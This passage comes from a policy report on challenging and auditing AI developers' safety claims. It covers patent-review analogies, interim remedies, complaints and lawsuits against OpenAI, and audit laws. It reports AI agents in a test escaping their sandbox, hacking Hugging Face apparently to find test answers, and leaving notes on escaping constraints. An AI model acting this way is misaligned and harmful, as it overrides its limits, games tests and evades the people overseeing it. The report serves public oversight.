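The latest change, announced in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), lets the judges again decide whether a petition is strong enough to hear, starting on 16 November. John Squires, the current Director, had taken over that decision in October 2025, along with the discretionary decisions. He still screens every petition first and can still issue discretionary denials, which accounted for most of the refusals.

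### Arguments for and against the restrictions

The office has several reasons for restricting access. Squires wanted a Senate-confirmed official to be accountable for the decision. He also worried that judges who chose which cases to hear might appear to be creating work for themselves, though he later wrote that this perception had no basis in fact. When the judges resumed choosing cases, he required a new panel to conduct each trial.

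Workload was another reason, because the same judges hear appeals from applicants whose patent applications the office has rejected. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026), the average wait for these appeals fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months in April 2026. This helps applicants a lot, but the office does not show how much of the drop came from hearing fewer challenges.

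Patent owners object to repeated challenges. C4IP points out that 54% of petitions are one of several against the same patent, and 35% target a patent that an earlier petition had already challenged. An owner who defeats one challenger has to start again with the next, because the first decision does not bind anyone else. A small company may run out of money or lose investors' trust in its patent. These harms are serious, but the 54% figure overstates the abuse. If an owner sues five companies, each has its own reason to defend itself, so five petitions are not evidence of harassment.

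Challengers reply that they now have to fight weak patents in court, at greater expense. In a study commissioned by Unified Patents, the Perryman Group estimates that the denials will eliminate $1.7 billion in litigation savings through 2030. Unified has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Stewart, who designed the 2025 policy, left the office in July 2026 to lobby for C4IP, an ally of patent owners.

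Squires refused 15% of petitions on discretionary grounds in September 2026, compared with about 60% in June 2025. He considers this a success and credits the parties with adapting to the policy. Some have adapted, by filing sooner or agreeing not to repeat their arguments in court. But companies that have given up on inter partes review no longer file petitions he could refuse, and the fall in petitions suggests that many have given up.

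Who brings a patent challenge now also affects whether it is heard. *Squires Says Tesla IPRs on Vehicle Gear Selection Control Patents Can Proceed* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Tesla's manufacturing in the United States counted in favour of hearing its petitions. Considering where a challenger manufactures may serve industrial policy, but it has no bearing on whether the patents are valid. A similar test for AI could exclude a foreign researcher who has conclusive evidence that a safeguard fails.

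Challengers have had little success asking courts to intervene, because Congress made the decision whether to hear a petition "final and nonappealable". Fish & Richardson's *Federal Circuit Denies All Mandamus Petitions Challenging Discretionary Denial Policies* describes a series of failed attempts to obtain an emergency order against the patent office between November 2025 and March 2026. In one case, the court compared the Director's choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. In another, *In re Google LLC*, the court let stand a refusal made because the patent had been in force for more than 14 years (Wallach, 2026). Google then asked the Supreme Court to take up the "settled expectations" rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Takes Fight Over Patent Office Rules to the Supreme Court* (2026).

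The office has also proposed making some restrictions permanent. Morrison Foerster's *Director Squires Reinforces PTAB's "Alternative to Litigation" Approach with IPR Denial* explains that the office would refuse a petition if a court had already upheld the patent claim against arguments that it was old or obvious, or if a court would probably hold a trial before the review ended. Other challengers would have to give up those arguments everywhere else to get a review. The office had not finalised the rule by mid-October 2026, when *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reported that a patent owners' group was pressing for its adoption.

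A legislature designing challenges for AI should leave much less to one official's discretion. It could require the tribunal to hear any challenge that meets a stated threshold, with a short list of exceptions, such as evidence that the tribunal has already considered. The tribunal would give reasons for each refusal, and a court could review them. Squires has issued many refusals as single-line orders, which don't show later challengers why those challenges were refused. But the tribunal could not control its workload by turning cases away, so its budget would have to grow with the number of challenges.

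### Rulings that arrive after the model has gone

A challenge can also fail by taking too long. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If someone had contested a claim about it that month and the case had taken as long as an average European patent opposition, the ruling would come in September 2027, long after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a survey described in the EPO's *Einspruch*, 72% of patent users were satisfied with the opposition procedure overall, but only 60% with its duration.

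A well-written safety claim would allow a much faster ruling. For example, the test in the earlier sample claim about biology filters takes each tester 40 hours, so a tribunal could run it in two or three weeks. Checking whether a filter was on could be equally quick if the developer had kept its logs. A dispute over whether the remaining risk is acceptable would take longer, but the tribunal could rule first on any premise it could test.

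If a developer releases a new model before the tribunal rules, it may argue that the case no longer matters. American courts normally dismiss a case once a ruling would have no practical effect, but they make an exception for short-lived disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The European Patent Office lets an opponent continue a case after the patent has lapsed, because the owner might still sue over earlier infringement. A tribunal for AI needs a similar power, because otherwise a developer that expected to lose could end the case by releasing a slightly different version.

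A tribunal has practical reasons to finish a challenge after the developer replaces the model. Customers may still be using the old model, and the new one may have the same filters or rely on the same tests. The ruling should therefore state exactly which premise was false. The developer would then have, say, 14 days to list every current claim that depends on that premise, and either withdraw each one or support it with new evidence. For example, if a tribunal found that a test of biological knowledge was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, that finding would apply to any later model whose safety claim relied on the same test.

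### What a ruling can undo

When the European Patent Office revokes a patent, the law treats the patent as never having had any effect. A competitor that sold the invention the year before did not infringe, and the owner's pending lawsuits over the patent fail. In the United States, when the patent office cancels a patent claim, pending lawsuits based on that claim also end, even if a court has already upheld the claim.

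The law can do this because a patent is itself a legal right. The physical and commercial effects are harder to reverse. A company that closed because of an invalid patent stays closed after the office revokes the patent. Licensees often cannot recover royalties they have already paid, and courts are reluctant to reopen a final judgment.

People rely on safety claims when deciding what to do. Correcting a claim can change their later decisions, but someone who has already used the model to steal medical records will still have the records. A tribunal could order compensation and cancel a legal benefit that the developer gained from the claim, such as a government contract, but it cannot restore the position people were in before they relied on the claim.

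Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, makes this worse because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer could still warn the people most at risk. For example, if the model was better at breaking into a type of software than the developer had claimed, the software's makers could fix the weaknesses it exploits. That might prevent a lot of harm, but there is no comparable fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

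### Interim remedies

Because a final ruling can come too late, the tribunal needs powers it can use while a case is under way.

| Remedy | What the developer must do | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Withdraw the model until the ruling | The evidence is strong, the possible harm is severe and nothing narrower would work |
| Restricted use | Block particular users, tools or subjects | The danger comes from uses the developer can identify |
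| Mandatory correction | Attach a notice to the claim and inform customers | The claim conflicts with evidence already before the tribunal |
| Shifted burden of proof | Prove the claim or withdraw it | The challenger has specific grounds and the developer holds the decisive records |

In the invented AI example used earlier, a false claim adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Together with $1 million a month of ordinary harm, this makes the expected harm about $84 million a month. Suspending the model would cost users $50 million a month, so suspension is a worthwhile remedy only if the claim is at least 59% likely to be false.

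Suppose instead that the developer blocks advanced biology questions from users whose identity it has not verified. If this costs users $2 million a month and removes 80% of the catastrophic risk, the restriction is worthwhile even if the claim is only 3% likely to be false. A tribunal could therefore order a narrow restriction on fairly weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence before suspending the model.

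In patent cases, interim orders usually favour the patent owner. A court may stop a competitor's sales before trial, but it normally requires the owner to post a bond to compensate the competitor if the order proves wrong. A watchdog group could not post a bond against losses of $50 million a month. If the legislature wants developers compensated for mistaken suspensions, the money will have to come from public funds or a fund that all developers pay into.

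A correction is much cheaper, but a rival could seek one just to frighten a developer's customers before a product launch. The tribunal should therefore take a first look at the evidence before ordering a notice. The notice should describe the dispute without suggesting that the claim is false.

Patent law offers a precedent for shifting the burden of proof. The owner of a patent on a manufacturing method can rarely see inside a competitor's factory. Under American law, if the owner shows that the competitor probably used the method and that reasonable efforts to find out for certain have failed, the competitor has to prove that it used a different one. Similarly, a former contractor's statement that a biology filter was off could oblige the developer to produce logs showing that it was on, and the developer would lose the challenge if it had kept none.

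An appeal should not automatically postpone these orders. At the EPO, an owner who appeals against revocation keeps the patent in force until the appeal ends, which can take years. If AI developers had the same right, they could keep advertising a claim that a tribunal had found false, and the model could be obsolete long before the appeal ended.

An interim order cannot recall weights once the developer has released them, so the tribunal must act before then. The law could require a developer to offer the model only from its own servers for, say, 60 days before releasing the weights, and extend the delay if a challenger produced credible evidence in that period. Users who want to run the model themselves would have to wait two months, and testers without the weights might miss abilities that further training would bring out. But the developer could still switch the model off during the delay.

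## How challenges to AI safety claims have fared

In 2026 there was no tribunal for AI safety claims, so people who thought a claim was false could complain publicly and hope an official would act, or sue under laws written for other purposes. The best-documented attempts are two complaints by the Midas Project and a lawsuit by California, all against OpenAI. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of them yet.

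### The February complaint

The Midas Project made its first complaint within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the company's own framework required to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It cited the framework and OpenAI's safety report for the model as evidence.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule covered only models with long-range autonomy. Nolan notes that OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report, but someone who read only the framework would not have known about it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Ambiguity is a weak excuse in any case, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release.

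The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this kind of autonomy, since an older, less capable OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. That is a reason for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark and still be poor at working alone for long. OpenAI's evidence was also inconclusive, because the company had no definitive test of autonomy.

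Nearly ten months later, the Attorney General's office does not appear to have announced any action. It may have looked into the complaint and found nothing wrong, or it may never have opened a case.

### The September complaint

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is now its official safety framework under California law. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework, on which the Midas Project based its February complaint, as its own approach to the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI promises safeguards suited to the model "as appropriate" but does not tie any level of cyber ability to a particular safeguard. If only the new framework is legally binding, there would be no clear rule to support a complaint like February's. OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy European rules, and there is no evidence that it chose the vaguer wording to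 avoid complaints.

The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It describes three tiers of ability for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI is still working out its approach.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that on 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. None of their system cards had a section matching any of the four categories. The Midas Project considered loss of control the most serious omission, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does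 not assess it.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the tiers themselves. The text says the company uses them "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are still "exploratory", and it contains no express promise to publish a model's tier. Readers could also work out Astra's cyberattack tier themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That closely matches the highest cyber tier in the new framework.

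The lack of a loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend. In the framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk, and will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". OpenAI could cite its test of whether Astra can do AI research, since the framework counts self-improvement as one way of losing control. But the framework also covers deception and evading human monitoring, which that test does not measure. No official action on this complaint is publicly known either, though the complaint is less than three months old.

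### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them and was running them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet except for an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

The models found an unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

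Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July. It said it had learned of the attack only days afterwards, when Hugging Face told it.

Officials reacted much faster than they had to the Midas Project. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop running such tests until it could show they were safe. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) lists warning signs from press reports, including that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Alabama opened an investigation later in August and California in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also describes reports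 of a widening federal investigation into several developers.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack, a break-in at a software company, did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting a "critical safety incident". Most of the law's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

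The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour, and KQED concludes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That conclusion is debatable, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking rather than escape. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to inform the state but not the public.

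A reporting rule based on harm leaves out near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still called the law strong in July, but by September he was describing the choice of a narrower law as a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

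### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tested its models. OpenAI had said it tested them under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and in environments secure enough to hold them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

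OpenAI's governance framework shows how hard it can be to prove such a statement false. The framework says that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing connections). This was probably accurate, since a sandbox did restrict connections, but many readers would have taken it to mean that a model could not get out. OpenAI could reply that the sentence appears in a list of protections against theft by insiders and was not a promise to contain models. The framework also says that OpenAI's environments are "continuously monitored", which is harder to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim.

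Bonta's case rests on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids misleading business practices, and public nuisance law allows the state to stop an activity that endangers the public. The title page does not list SB 53. Under the older laws, a judge can fine OpenAI and, unlike under SB 53, can also order it to change its practices and give up profits.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend mainly on how the court counts violations. Counting one violation for each of 80 incidents would bring the fines to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting one for each of a million misled customers would bring them to $2.5 billion.

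In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been minor rather than comparable to the attack, but others were clearly serious. The state alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites, and that other agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

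The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing it by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. He alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to share information. The complaint gives only the state's side, and investigators and companies often argue about how much a subpoena covers. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records.

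OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI may be able to argue that it was no more careless than other companies, since they have the same problem, but that would not rebut the allegation that it told the public its tests were secure. By early December, there appears to have been no ruling, settlement or formal answer from OpenAI.

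In November four private non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite the companies' own warnings as evidence that the technology is dangerous and state that the companies "are not wrong". The groups are therefore challenging the companies' conduct more than their safety claims. They may also struggle to establish standing, the legal right to bring a challenge, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property.

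### When the errors came to light, and what changed

The three cases against OpenAI can be compared on when the alleged error came to light, who found it, what evidence they had and whether anybody corrected it.

| | February complaint | September complaint | California's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found before harm? | Yes, as far as is known | Only after the July attack, though nobody has shown that the omission contributed to it | No |
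| Found by whom? | The Midas Project | The Midas Project | Hugging Face, the victim |
| With what evidence? | Published documents | Published documents | Signs of the intrusion in its own systems |
| Anything corrected? | Nothing publicly known | Nothing publicly known | OpenAI changed its practices, but no court has ordered it to |

The Midas Project complained within days of one release and eleven days after another. Both complaints involved a dispute about wording and no victim, and officials took no visible action on either. By contrast, fifteen states sent a letter about the attack on Hugging Face within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. A tribunal required to rule on every challenge that met a stated threshold would have had to rule on both Midas Project complaints, whoever was right.

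The attack also led to changes without any ruling. In August OpenAI said it would slow down developing new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These changes may well have prevented further incidents. But no independent body has decided which of OpenAI's earlier statements were false, so customers still do not know which ones to disregard.

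Three cases against one company are far too few to show how well challenges work. Even if officials acted on three out of four such complaints, they would still ignore two in a row one time in sixteen, and California may be investigating these two in private. The sample is also biased, because it includes only cases that attracted a watchdog or a prosecutor.

The cases also don't show that OpenAI is less honest or less careful than its competitors. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other developers may have missed such escapes or kept quiet about them. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is evidence against its safeguards, but the company had at least counted them.

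### What a formal check could have caught

An official with no technical training could have spotted the omission behind the September complaint. The governance framework names four categories of risk, so the official could have checked each system card for four assessments, or for a reason why one was missing. The check could have been made in June, when OpenAI released the preview of GPT-5.6. It probably would not have prevented the July attack, because the models involved were running in an internal test with their filters off, and at least one was unreleased. But OpenAI would have had to state in writing, a few weeks before the attack, how likely it was to lose control of its models.

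A formal check might also have prevented the February dispute, but less reliably. An official using the earlier checklist would return a rule whose key terms were undefined. But Calvin thought OpenAI's rule was clear, and an official could easily have agreed. An examiner with access to the model would have had to determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods.

The claims about secure testing needed the most thorough examination. A formal check could have made OpenAI state them more precisely, such as that no model under test can contact an outside computer except through the package service, and that staff will know within an hour if one does. To test whether these claims were true, an examiner could have attacked the sandbox, but might well have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own staff did not know about.

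Monitoring would have been easier to test. The examiner could have placed a harmless program inside the sandbox, given it a temporary route to an outside server, and timed how long OpenAI staff took to notice. The examiner could also have asked for records of earlier escapes. If the state's allegations are right, those records would have shown that agents were escaping weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

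## Combining examination with later challenge

No regulator could inspect a developer's sandboxes and internal records to check every claim, and most claims don't justify it. A mixed design reserves examination for the claims that would do the most harm if false. The regulator audits a random sample of the rest, and outsiders can challenge any claim, including one that an examiner has passed.

### How the parts support each other

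The legislature should decide which claims are grave, because developers would have an incentive to call their own claims ordinary. It could start from the threshold in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) and require examination of any claim that, if false, could conceal a risk of that size. A claim that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen would qualify. So would most safety claims about a model whose weights the developer plans to release, since nobody can recall weights after their release. A claim that a model keeps customers' chats private usually would not qualify.

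Examination happens before anyone relies on a claim, but an examiner may miss a lapse that doesn't show in the filing, and the developer may change the model a week later. Challengers can address both problems. For example, a contractor who learns in the sixth month that a filter is switched off can bring that evidence to the tribunal, whatever the examiner concluded.

Challengers tend to ignore false claims that hurt nobody in particular, but random audits examine some of them. If each filing contains 18 ordinary claims and auditors pick one claim in five at random, there is a 98% chance that they will pick at least one from any given filing. No developer could therefore count on avoiding an audit.

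Auditors should also recheck some of the high-stakes claims that examiners have passed, to estimate how many false claims examiners miss. The regulator can then adjust the system based on what the audits find. For example, if audits find that a third of claims about secure testing are false, examiners should start checking those claims before release.

### How an approval can discourage challenges

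Examination can also make challenges rarer. Suppose one claim in ten is false and examiners catch half of the false ones. About 5% of the claims that pass are then false, so challengers have less reason to investigate them. Investigating less is sensible if the examiners really do catch half. But if they catch only 1% of false claims, 9.9% of the claims that pass are false, and challengers who believe the examiners catch half will investigate too few.

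An approval can also have legal force. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes an early version of California's SB 813 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The article also describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut under which certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

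California dropped the shield from the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. That is a better rule, but a jury may still be impressed that a state-designated expert found nothing wrong, so it should also hear what the expert didn't check. A companion law, AB 1405, makes this easier by requiring auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence.

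Examiners could also publish their doubts instead of simply passing a developer's claims. Anthropic has proposed that independent evaluators state publicly whether they disagree with any key claim in a developer's risk report, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A challenger could then start with any premise an evaluator had doubted.

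### What the laws and bills would check

No American law yet combines examination, random audits and a right to challenge. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits. California has passed two laws on who may carry out audits, and its November recommendations would require independent testing. In the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate checks.

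| Measure | What the examiner checks | When | Who examines | Power to stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's framework and the law's disclosure rules | Yearly | An auditor the developer hires | None | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law, or an AI system's risks | No schedule | Registered auditors and designated verifiers | None | Signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028 and registry by 2029 |
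| California's November recommendations | Compliance with standards set by the state | Throughout training, development and deployment | Independent testers | Emergency shutdown by the state | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | An auditor the developer hires | None | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Introduced July 2026 |

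The table includes both compliance audits, which check whether a developer kept its own rules, and adequacy audits, which check whether those rules make it safe enough. A compliance auditor would struggle to find a breach of OpenAI's promise of safeguards "as appropriate", but might fail a more careful company for missing a precise target it had set itself.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

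The audit covers every duty in the section of the law that requires a framework. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the law, read literally, requires the auditor to judge some of the developer's safety claims as well as its compliance. But the auditor does not have to say whether the framework itself is good.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It does not require developers to hire one. An earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards, but the final law only provides for criteria for the assessors.

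From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must give their report to the company they audited, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A challenger might therefore never see the auditor's list of what the audit left out.

OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software industry association opposed them because separate state rules could conflict with national and international standards still being developed. The worry is reasonable, but SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. Since no California law yet requires an outside audit of the largest developers, the two laws' immediate effect is to prepare a supply of auditors.

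The November recommendations would create the demand. The Governor of California proposes standards, testing, and a requirement that developers have verified plans for containing and shutting down a model. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals come closest to examination before release, although the announcement leaves open whether a failed test would block a release. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

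The FRONTIER Act separates compliance from adequacy most clearly. It would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. Yet few people would accept a 5% yearly risk of such a catastrophe. Regulations under the bill could set a stricter test, but the definition is easily read as setting this one.

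The verifier would report at least every six months, but developers could release models without waiting for a report. OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, were close enough together to fall between two reports. If the verifier found a weakness, it would recommend a correction, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do. The bill sets no penalty for refusing, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

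A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day. This power would be strong in an emergency, but it would not cover a model whose safeguards are merely inadequate.

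Developers disagree about how much power a government should have over risky models. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic would let the government block a model that outside evaluators find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

The bill also avoids two problems described earlier. It would make developers report any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. The bill would let a federal official, rather than the developer, decide whether a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad.

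The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If a successor with the same provisions became law, it could displace the state rules, including the Illinois audits. Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its own requirements only if the substitute's audits are at least as rigorous, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

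### What outsiders could do

None of these measures gives an outsider the right to a ruling on a safety claim. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. AB 1405 lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency may investigate. An investigation could expose a careless audit, but it would not correct the developer's claim.

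According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois, like New York, expressly bars private lawsuits under its AI safety law. California's SB 53 does not expressly bar them, but the only private suits it specifically authorises are employees' retaliation claims. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer demand a hearing to contest an emergency order, but would not let a watchdog group demand one when the Secretary declined to act.

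A modest amendment to these laws could require officials to publish a reasoned answer, within a fixed time, to any public complaint that identifies a specific claim and gives evidence against it. This would bring the laws much closer to the mixed design.

### Who picks and pays the examiner

Under both the Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its examiner. Both forbid payments that depend on the result, and neither side may own a stake in the other. But an examiner who writes a harsh report may still lose the next contract. Examiners may also hope for a job with the developer. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit.

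Hadfield has developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide how safe a model must be and license several private bodies to check. These bodies would compete to find better ways of checking, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that proved unreliable. Supporters argue that officials understand the technology less well than developers do and cannot rewrite detailed rules fast enough.

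Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem. This threat is weak where failures are rare, and the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Fathom supports competing verifiers but concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally than mandatory ones, and it thinks checks on the gravest claims should be mandatory.

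The best argument for government evaluators is that they don't depend on developers for business. They can also use secret intelligence about attackers' aims, and a legislature can give them the power to demand evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the oversight he thinks AI needs with that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, though he wants qualified third parties to do the testing.

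Aviation also shows how a public agency can come to depend on the industry it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A government that cannot pay enough to hire AI experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

AI Frontiers favors compulsory insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to investigate carefully and charge more for a dangerous model. This argument is persuasive for ordinary harm, and insurance does not require officials to know which safeguards work best.

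An insurer's financial incentive to check a safety claim is much weaker for catastrophes, because a policy would cover so little of the damage. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion towards a trillion-dollar disaster has only a thousandth of society's incentive.

A regulator can stop developers from choosing their examiners without doing the testing itself. It could collect a fee from each developer, pick a licensed verifier at random and pay the verifier from the pooled fees. According to Fathom, Anthropic's proposal already includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests how much difference these arrangements could make.

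### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Factories chose and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

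Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up, not that their equipment was poor. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one.

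The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the reduction. The auditors had no new power to close a factory. More honest reporting was enough to change behaviour, presumably because owners expected the regulator to act on the reports.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. AI developers' safety claims would also be harder to check. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement within weeks and compare it with a fixed limit, but there is no such limit for "low" catastrophic risk. Only a few organisations can examine the most capable models, so a random draw might keep selecting the same two or three, and each would know the developers well.

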